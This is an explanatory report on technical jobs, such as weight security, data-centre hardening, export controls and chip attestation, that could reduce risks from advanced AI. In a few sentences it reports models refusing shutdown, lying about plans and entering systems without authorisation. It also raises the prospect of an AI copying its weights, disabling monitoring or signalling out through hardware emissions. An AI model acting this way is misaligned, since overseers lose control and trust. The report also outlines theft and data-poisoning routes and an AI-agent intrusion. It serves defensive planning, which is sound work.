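# Technical jobs outside safety research that could reduce risks from advanced AI

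## What the jobs are and how they could lower risk

AI safety research aims to make the aims and behaviour of AI models safe, or to understand and measure them. Most technical workers do something else, but some of their work affects the same risks. Security engineers affect who can steal a powerful model. Chip designers can make it easier or harder to find out where a processor is and what it is computing. Data centre engineers, export-control specialists, software maintainers and biodefence engineers also do work that bears on these risks. Such work could lower the risk, but the size of the reduction is hard to estimate and varies a good deal from job to job.

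### Models, chips and data centres

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. In training, software sets these strengths by running huge numbers of examples through the network and adjusting the connections when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, describes this process. The numbers that training produces, called the model weights, are for practical purposes a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model afterwards.

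Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. It comes from AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks need. *AI hardware*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that training one of the most capable models takes months and thousands of these chips, each of which can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Ordinary processors can't replace them, because AI chips do this work tens to thousands of times more efficiently. The chips exchange data constantly, so companies pack them close together in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers that use a lot of electricity. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

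Weights and chips need different kinds of protection. An employee can steal weights by copying them to a personal account, which leaves the original in place. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. Their supply chain runs through few firms, and a large cluster uses a lot of power. For these reasons, many proposals to regulate AI start with the hardware.

### The harms at issue

These jobs could help prevent four kinds of harm. Criminals, terrorists or hostile states might misuse a model, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. An AI system might act against the intentions of the people who run it, which researchers call misalignment. Such a system could copy its weights to another location or disable the software that monitors it. States might race to build stronger AI because they can't trust each other to stop. And a small group that controls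 a powerful enough model might use it to seize power.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. They also report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas. In *AI security*, 80,000 Hours described models that by June 2026 had refused to be shut down, lied about their plans and entered systems without authorisation, but judged that none could yet carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish without human help. Developers have released stronger models since then. The case for worrying about a race between states or a seizure of power still rests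 mostly on argument.

80,000 Hours says that most of the worst outcomes are "downstream of security failures". This is plausible for theft and for an AI system that escapes its controls. It fits a seizure of power less well, because the people who lawfully control a model may abuse it without any security failure. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, warning that secure and well-behaved AI could still help its controllers take power.

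### Where safety research ends

In her survey *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver, a staff member at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, separates security work from anything that depends on heavy machine-learning research. Her examples of work that does are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), training models to have the right aims, and experiments on whether models scheme. She adds that the two areas overlap.

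An engineer might build the software that safety researchers use to measure how a model behaves. The software starts many copies of the model, gives each a task and records what happens. Other people decide what to test and what a result would mean, while the engineer has to make the system fast, reliable and hard to tamper with. This job is outside safety research, at least until the engineer begins to design the tests.

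A cryptographer who designs chip attestation does research and may publish papers about it, but this job is also outside safety research because its subject is a piece of hardware, regardless of which model runs on it. Attestation lets a chip produce a signed statement about its identity or the software it runs, which others can check without trusting the chip's owner.

The same person may well do both safety research and other technical work that reduces AI risk over a career. 80,000 Hours says in *Technical governance* that research on the technical side of AI policy needs many of the same skills as safety research.

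### How the career advice arose

The idea that such jobs deserve attention from people worried about catastrophe is fairly recent. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, set it out in a post on careers in information security, the work of keeping unauthorised people from reading or altering information. They expected states and others to try to steal the technology of leading AI projects. Theft would make it more likely that a malicious or careless actor was the first to use very powerful AI, and it would intensify any race between projects, leaving less time for safety research. They thought security expertise could also be used for cryptographic methods that would let one AI project prove to another how it was using its compute.

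Part of Zabel and Muehlhauser's case was that Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a security expert to help the organisations it funded, and had found nobody. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, running large teams in jobs their profession recognised. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that organisations focused on catastrophic risks would want more than 25 such experts within ten years.

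In an early list of ideas outside its priority paths, 80,000 Hours wrote that information security might be as promising as the paths it recommended, but that it had not investigated the field much. In April 2023, *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* ranked the field among the highest-impact paths 80,000 Hours had studied. Its reasons were similar to those of 2019, but it added that AI companies had told 80,000 Hours these jobs were important and hard to fill. It also cited an official US projection that jobs for security analysts would grow 35% from 2021 to 2031. That growth would help people who train in security and then can't find an AI-related job, but it has no bearing on whether the work lowers risk.

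By September 2023, 80,000 Hours had also published a review of careers in AI hardware. The charity wanted people who understood chips to move into policy and research. It valued jobs at chip companies mainly as training, because better or cheaper chips could speed up AI development.

In its June 2026 review of AI security, 80,000 Hours covers much more than the theft of secrets. It now divides the work into protecting AI from outside attackers, stopping AI systems that act against their operators, and checking that companies and states comply with rules. It reports the greatest shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It advises people with security experience to apply for jobs now, because they can learn what they need to know about AI faster than an AI specialist can learn security.

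These sources are connected, so their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to several. Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. People in this circle do know the field well, and they have published their doubts along with their advice.

### Four routes from a job to lower risk

The most direct way to lower risk is to keep dangerous models away from attackers. 80,000 Hours describes several kinds of attack. A spy might read secrets from the physical side effects of a chip's operation, and a disloyal employee might copy files. Attackers might also tamper with training data so that the finished model misbehaves when it receives a hidden signal or secretly serves someone else's ends. Security engineers, hardware specialists and data centre designers work to prevent these attacks. If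 they succeed, fewer groups can run the most capable models without safeguards, and a state that is ahead has less reason to rush out of fear that its models will be stolen. This work does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights.

An AI model can do damage without being stolen, so engineers also limit and record what AI systems do. A company may give an AI system wider access to its internal networks than any single employee has, and the system can act across them faster than a person can intervene. It can also write and run its own code, including code that the designers of its isolated environment did not foresee. Software and infrastructure engineers build the permissions that restrict such a system, the isolated environments in which it runs and the logs that record what it did. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they do not require anyone to know the model's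 aims, which safety researchers cannot currently establish reliably.

Another route to lower risk is the engineering needed to make AI laws and treaties enforceable. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip within months that had the same underlying design and one specification just under the threshold. People who understood chips could have predicted this. A treaty to limit the training of powerful models would be harder to enforce, since each side would want proof that the other was not training one in secret. Export-control specialists trace where chips go, while chip designers and cryptographers work on ways to check a chip's location and workload. This route bears most directly on a race between states. It could also make a seizure of power harder, if outsiders had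 to inspect every large training run.

The last route is to make society harder to harm, regardless of who has the model or what they intend. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks, and they argue for it because other safeguards will sometimes fail. Software maintainers contribute by repairing flaws before attackers find them, and biodefence engineers by building equipment that detects or blocks disease. Unlike protecting secrets, this route can reduce risks from open-weight models. It is also the most crowded route. Chaver leaves securing critical infrastructure off her list of priorities because it already attracts comparatively ample money and staff.

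The routes can work against each other. Chaver lists objections to security work, including that it may concentrate power or tempt a rival to strike before a well-guarded project succeeds. On chips, 80,000 Hours worries that cutting some countries off from compute could raise international tension, and that bad actors could exploit a system built to monitor how others use compute.

### Three questions and three grades of evidence

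Whether a job lowers risk depends on whether the method works technically, whether anyone will adopt it, and whether an extra worker speeds it up, because good intentions and a plausible route are not enough to show that it does.

Chaver notes the objection that a truly superintelligent AI would evade any security people put in place, so only its aims would matter. She finds this view reasonable but replies that security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has learned to give it the right aims.

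Chaver describes how successful ideas tend to be adopted. A policy research group defines a problem and proposes a solution, a technical organisation turns the proposal into something usable, and companies then adopt it because a customer, a standard or a law requires it. The idea of checking where chips are located has gone through much of this process. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted it, the Trump administration mentioned it in its AI action plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. Many other proposals have stopped at the research paper because few organisations outside the AI companies exist to build them. Another obstacle is that buyers demand far less protection than they would need against a determined state attacker.

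Even if a method passes both tests, the next person hired to work on it may add little. If Nvidia would have built its feature on the same date without a particular engineer, that engineer's marginal contribution is close to zero. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 that a member of a security team does a lot of good if they are better than their replacement or understand the safety problem better. A shortage of qualified people makes it more likely that a new hire will meet this condition, but does not guarantee it.

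Claims about these jobs also differ in the support behind them, and it helps to sort them into three grades:

- **Deployed and measured.** Someone uses the method in earnest and has counted the results. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. In their first month with it, 80,000 Hours reports, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in the whole previous year. A count of repaired bugs is still some distance from a count of attacks averted.
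- **Shown in a prototype.** The method works in a trial, but nobody yet depends on it. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, a page that carries the charity's recent posts, describes a pilot by the British hardware lab Amodo Design, which reruns a cluster's work on a separate server to check that the cluster is only running an agreed model. In 2019 the checking of compute use was a suggestion in a blog post.
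- **Argued only.** The reasoning may be good, but no trial has tested it. That China and the United States would accept limits on training if they could check each other's compliance is a claim of this sort.

A low grade is a reason for doubt, but not always a reason to avoid a job. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Someone choosing a job faces a similar dilemma. Amodo's chief executive, Tom Milton, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that special hardware for checking compute has to be designed, tested for security, attacked by experts from both sides and manufactured before anyone can rely on it. If the two countries struck a deal next month, he says, the only way to verify it would be to shut the data centres down.

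## Keeping AI models from being stolen

A company can start protecting its model weights without a treaty, a law or a new chip, because it already controls who can log in to its servers and what those servers can send out. Much of the work of protecting the weights, which may be the company's most valuable asset, is ordinary corporate security that banks and defence contractors have practised for decades.

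### What a thief gains

Stealing and running a model is far cheaper than training one. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 2 bytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 can hold the whole model, though a thief would want a few more for working space. At $30,000 each, 25 chips cost $750,000, a tiny fraction of what the developer spent. Serving millions of users would take far more hardware, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency might need only a handful of copies.

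Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the company's safeguards. Anthropic describes filters that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. These filters run alongside the model on the company's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without them. The thief can then remove the model's own refusals by retraining it. The company also can't cut off access to a stolen copy, as it can for a customer by closing their account.

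AI companies have worried about model theft for some years. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models, gives the example of a model that could enable the production of weapons of mass destruction if a malicious actor stole it. More recently, in June 2026, Anthropic was selling the public a limited model, Fable, while restricting the more capable Mythos for fear of cyberattacks. The Associated Press reported a US official's statement that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The agency declined to comment.

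In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them said they regularly used other models for security work, including open ones. They were asking the government to lift an order that had cut off access to the Mythos models, so they had some reason to play down the danger. Still, if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, guarding one model's weights is less useful.

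### How a theft could happen

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference, identifies 38 distinct methods of attack. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote it for the American research organisation RAND. *Picking AI’s Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sorts these methods into RAND's nine categories, beginning with running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

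An outside attacker may exploit a software flaw that the company has not fixed, or a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix exists yet. Tricking an employee into giving up a password is often easier. Once inside, the attacker moves from one machine to the next, collecting permissions, until they reach one that can read the model's weights.

Insiders can steal a model without breaking in. An employee of the company or of one of its partners might copy the files for money, out of conviction, or under threat from a foreign government. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that someone at a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

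Suppliers also give attackers ways in, because AI companies use software and chips from other firms, often in buildings they don't own. An attacker who inserts malicious code into a trusted software update can reach every machine that installs it. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to remove its storage or attach a device to it, and a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. At the extreme, RAND considers a military takeover of the site.

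### The five security levels

No company can stop every attack, so Nevo and colleagues define five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, defined by the staff, time and money behind an operation.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
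| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

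The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. The same intelligence agency may be the attacker at either level, depending on how badly it wants a particular model. A company that has withstood years of routine state espionage therefore can't assume it would withstand a determined attempt by the same state. SL5 requires specialised buildings and hardware as well as good practice, and engineers are still developing a standard for it.

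Nevo and colleagues also propose a benchmark set of protective measures for each level. They base these on expert judgement about which attackers could carry out which attacks, and nobody has tested an SL4 system against a real hundred-person operation. Engineers and managers can still use the scale as a common way to state a target, and others can use it to question a claim like "our models are secure."

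### What security engineers build

Infrastructure engineers usually start by finding every copy of a model. There can be copies on the training cluster, versions saved earlier in the run, copies on the servers that handle customer requests, and perhaps one on a machine that a researcher once used for an experiment. Each copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the model, so the engineers delete the ones nobody needs and move the rest onto a few systems that they can watch closely.

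Security engineers then reduce the number of people who can reach the model's weights, and require two people for each access. Under two-party authorisation, an engineer who needs the weights files a request with a reason, a colleague approves it, and the system grants access for a limited time and records what happens. To see why both measures matter, suppose each authorised person has a 1% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 authorised people, the chance of at least one thief is 63%, and with ten it is just under 10%. If a theft requires two thieves, the chance falls to 26% with 100 people and 0.4% with ten.

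The real figures will be worse than this. An outside attacker who takes over the login system may control many accounts at once, so the chances of each account being compromised are not independent. Colleagues who trust each other also approve requests without reading them, particularly if thirty arrive a day. Part of the engineer's job is to make requests rare enough that the approver pays attention.

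Most researchers need only to question the model, train it further or measure what happens inside it, and they can do this without a copy of the model file. Engineers can give them a hardened interface, a program that accepts a fixed set of requests, checks each one and returns only the result. But useful results can reveal a lot. A researcher studying a model's inner workings may want to read millions of internal values, and a thief could request the same values. Every new kind of request needs a review, and researchers who find the interface too slow will look for a way around it.

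Engineers can also set a computer to run only approved programs, so that an intruder can't simply install tools. They can require a review before anyone changes the code that handles the weights. Confidential computing can keep the weights encrypted while a chip is using them, which offers some protection from the staff of a cloud provider. Nevo and colleagues recommend several layers like these because any one may fail.

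Insider-threat programmes include background checks, a way for colleagues to report worries, and monitoring of technical records for odd patterns, such as an employee repeatedly opening systems unrelated to their job. False alarms are a serious problem. If a company has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its monitoring wrongly flags 1% of honest people, investigators will have about 30 innocent suspects. Close surveillance may also make employees more reluctant to raise safety concerns outside the company.

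Finally, the company pays outsiders to attack it. A "red team" might start with an ordinary employee's laptop and account, as a bribed insider would, and try to reach the weights. The company learns how far the team got and how long its defenders took to notice. If three people fail in two weeks, that is only weak evidence of safety, because SL4 is meant to stop operations involving 100 people for a year. RAND still listed outside tests among the steps AI organisations could take right away, along with insider-threat programmes and cutting the number of people with access.

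### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are very large files, which helps the defender. An intruder can copy passwords or customer lists out of a network in seconds, but copying a model takes longer. If engineers limit how quickly data can leave the place where the weights are stored, an intruder who has defeated every other control still needs time to copy them out.

The time it takes to copy a model's parameters over a network is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the transfer rate. One trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

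A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the numbers less precise, but the model often loses little of its ability. The file shrinks to half a terabyte, so it transfers in a quarter of the time, and seven H100s could hold the model instead of 25.

| Outbound limit | 16 bits per parameter (2 terabytes) | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
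|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit gives the company time to notice a theft. An intruder who sends data at 1 megabit per second for a week copies about 76 gigabytes, under 4% of the full file or 15% of the compressed one. If the company detects the leak at that point, the thief has a fragment that probably won't run. If nobody is watching, the limit only delays the loss by weeks or months.

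The limit also has to apply to total traffic, because someone with 100 separate connections, each allowed 1 megabit per second, could copy the full file in less than two days. A company that sells access to a model also has to let the model's answers leave its network. A million simultaneous conversations, each receiving 200 characters a second, add up to 1.6 gigabits per second, and an attacker who could disguise the weights as answers at that rate could copy them in less than three hours. So engineers have to put the strictest limits on systems that hold weights but don't serve the public, and check that what leaves the public-facing systems is text for customers. These measures don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

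Anthropic has introduced limits on outbound data. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which the company published in May 2025, calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Anthropic expected to later make the limits low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights before anyone noticed. It did not publish the limit it had set.

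### Where the companies stand

Anthropic introduced those limits as one of more than 100 controls, along with two-party authorisation for access to weights, stricter review of changes and lists of approved software. Together they form the security half of its AI Safety Level 3 standard, or ASL-3, which it first applied to the model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 and RAND's similarly named SL3 belong to separate scales. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

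Anthropic's policy lists the attackers its standard covers, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, and defines "basic" insider risk as risk from people who have no access to systems that process the weights. The standard is therefore close to SL3 for outside attackers but weaker for insiders, since it doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal a model.

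The post's main complaint is about the large cloud companies that own the data centres where Anthropic runs its models. Anthropic's weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that this should include teams at the cloud companies, whose staff can physically reach the machines. The argument is serious, but its strength depends on whether someone with physical access to a server could extract the weights, which outsiders can't determine without knowing how the hardware protects the data.

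In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security of roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once the company rates a model's capability in a dangerous area as "High".

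These documents show what the companies intend and, in Anthropic's case, which controls it says it has installed. They contain little about how the controls performed under attack. In July 2026 RAND, which devised the scale, wrote that the measures required at the lower levels match industry best practice, but said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" it. On the three grades of evidence, the basic controls are in use, but nobody has published a count of the thefts they prevented.

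### Two incidents in autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its conference rooms, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company reported it to the FBI, which arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded the engineer about half a dozen times in September near the room, which the engineer was not authorized to use. The complaint also says the engineer repeatedly asked an office software tool about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. The room had no camera when the device was planted. OpenAI added one, and the FBI says it recorded the engineer returning to check behind the television. These details come from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication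 that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. They said the Saudi government had originally paid for the tickets for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the family's flight. The defence replied that the member of the military was a relative by marriage, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

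On 24 November a judge agreed to release the engineer on $1 million bail, with a trial due in January. The defence argued that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors opposed the release and said the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

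A hidden microphone can't carry off 2 terabytes of weights, but it can pick up what people say about how they build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion to its work on weights, lists 44 methods of attack on this know-how and notes that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so engineers can't lock it in one place, and limiting outbound data does almost nothing to protect it. A competitor that has the know-how still has to pay for a training run, but it may need a smaller one.

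The second incident was an intrusion that began with permission. Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and report them, and the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to do this. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. On 26 October it disclosed that the agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and administration. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, as Chowdhary reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026).

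Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's replies. It said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026).

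The two companies still disagree about the episode's significance. Cathedral's draft report presented it as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic sells a product that customers have to trust. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft for the *Washington Post*, thought the researchers had found significant problems. He described the risk from connected outside software as common and difficult, but said Anthropic could have managed it better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

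Anthropic says the separation between business software and weights held. This is mildly reassuring, but the test stopped at the business systems, so it provides little evidence about what a patient attacker could have done from there. Salary records and internal messages can help an attacker work out whom to bribe or how to write a convincing fake email. The speed is also worrying. RAND bases its levels on how many people, months and dollars an attacker has, and AI agents change how much a small team can do with each. A system that could stop ten skilled people in 2024 might not stop the same team using good agents in 2026.

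### Whether guarding weights is worth it

There is a good argument that security work at AI companies achieves little. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so anyone who wants a given capability can wait and download it for free. Those who don't want to wait can copy a closed model without stealing its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation.

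Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gives a copyist less than stealing the weights would. Someone with the weights has all of the model's abilities and can ask it anything for as long as they like. A copyist needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the resulting model is good mainly at the things the copyist asked about. If the original model refuses to help with a biological weapon, its answers contain little to learn from on that subject. Its owner can also look for accounts that behave like copyists and close them.

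Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, only works if the copier can query the original model. A company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing anything comparable, and some models never go on sale. An outsider who wants a model that isn't publicly available has to steal it.

Protecting weights therefore helps mostly by delaying when others get a model's capabilities. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, releases it in May, and open-weight models match it the following January. A thief who takes the weights on the first day has the capability a year before it is free to download, while one who takes them in September has it four months early. Copying the model through its outputs can't begin until May. The same security measures prevent much more harm if they are in place when training ends than if the company adds them after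 release.

Those months reduce harm only if people use them; otherwise the same harm happens later. Defenders can use a restricted model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have anything as good, as the Firefox team did with early access to Mythos. Governments can prepare for a capability they know is coming. The gap may also narrow, which would further weaken the case for guarding released models, though the case for guarding unreleased ones would remain.

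If four companies have models of similar strength, an attacker needs to steal only the least protected one, so no company can prevent such a theft alone. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its framework that its precautions would have much less value to society unless other developers adopted similar ones. Security staff are scarce, and the companies with the strongest teams also tend to attract the best applicants. A capable engineer might therefore do more to prevent a theft at a company that is slightly behind on models and well behind on security.

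## Building data centres that can resist a state attacker

An AI company can limit outbound traffic or require two people for each access within months. A new building, a new kind of chip and a fully vetted staff take longer, and the company needs all three to reach SL5, the security level meant to stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

Radio shielding has to enclose a room on every side, so builders would have to clear halls full of working chips to add it to a finished data centre. Chip designers fix a chip's security features before "tapeout", when they send the finished design to the factory. A customer who asks for a feature after that has to wait for a later model. Vetting staff is slow too, and a company that began it in an emergency would have to lock out most of its engineers until they had passed.

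Nevo and colleagues warned in 2024 that adequate security could require immediate investment well beyond what companies were on course to make. Construction has gone ahead anyway. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reported that American operators spent 40% more on physical assets in 2024 than in 2022, and judged that their data centres were not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

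### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, has worked since March 2025 on what an SL5 facility would need. In March 2026 it published its first draft, version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic among the contributors, but this does not mean that they endorse the text.

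The Task Force wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to work at SL5 today. The draft therefore covers only what a company has to begin years ahead, such as construction, chip procurement and vetting. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more used internally than sold. The group says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after companies reach that point.

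Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay takes existing controls and adds stricter instructions, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The draft has 43 controls in ten families.

| Family | Controls | One of its demands |
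|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware cap on data leaving the systems that hold weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Physical inspection of critical hardware for tampering |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Chip contracts that specify security features |
| System and information integrity | 5 | AI chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to authorise critical operations on weights |
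| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Interlocking double doors at every entrance |
| Personnel security | 3 | A sensitivity level for every job |
| Configuration management | 1 | No unapproved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Proof of identity between chips before they exchange data |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat team drawn from several departments |

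A full SL5 facility would need many more controls, including most of those in the baselines that already protect classified American systems.

### Buildings and people

Facility engineers would build what the standard calls Red Zones, following the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

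The shielding matters because working electronics give off faint radio signals, and a nearby receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from them. Fluctuations in a power line can also leak information. For racks that process protected models, Thiergart and colleagues ask for enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. They also want the enclosures because an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels.

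Only staff at the highest of five sensitivity levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances. The company rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months and those at the lowest every 18 months.

Staff vetting is probably the weakest part of the plan. A private company can search only the records it can legally access, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors employees. Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting may not be enough against a state and that companies may need the government's help. They also let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but say it is an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance.

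### Networks, and why training across sites is hard

Network engineers would cut the SL5 network off from all outside networks, including the internet. Within it, the systems that can read protected weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Nobody may write and run code interactively in an enclave. Engineers test and cryptographically sign each program before installing it. AI-run experiments happen elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments. A company couldn't sell a model to the public from such a network, because no customer could connect to it.

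Traffic between buildings on the SL5 network passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake doesn't expose it. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives.

Limiting bandwidth causes serious trouble for companies that train one model in several places. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft, which joins distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train together in near real time. During training, each site works out how every parameter should change, and the sites then pool these corrections. For a 2-terabyte model, a full set of corrections is as large as the model. Pooling them every 20 seconds would take a link of 800 gigabits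 per second, over which a thief could copy the entire model in 20 seconds. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing the model would take about half a year, but so would a single exchange of corrections.

Couriers carrying encrypted drives could manage perhaps one data exchange a day, compared with 4,320 if sites exchanged data every 20 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily exchange by drive as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. They say that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules, and they ask for better ideas. Distributed-systems engineers could help by inventing a method that lets sites exchange far less data, which would improve both security and speed.

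A data centre also has to take in data, and controls on what leaves do not keep out tampered training data. The draft requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it, but according to the draft, current screening fails against sophisticated attackers.

### Confidential computing and attestation

A chip normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it, and whoever controls the server can then read the data. Confidential computing adds a region of memory that the hardware prevents everyone else from reading, including the server's administrators. With attestation, the owner of the weights can check what is running there before sending anything. On an AI chip the process goes roughly like this:

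1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Changing even one character of the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. The owner of the weights sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprint, so an attacker can't reuse an old statement.
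4. The owner checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. If both match, the owner releases the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The server's main processor, which has its own protected region, encrypts the weights before they cross to the AI chip. The chip decrypts them only inside its protected memory.

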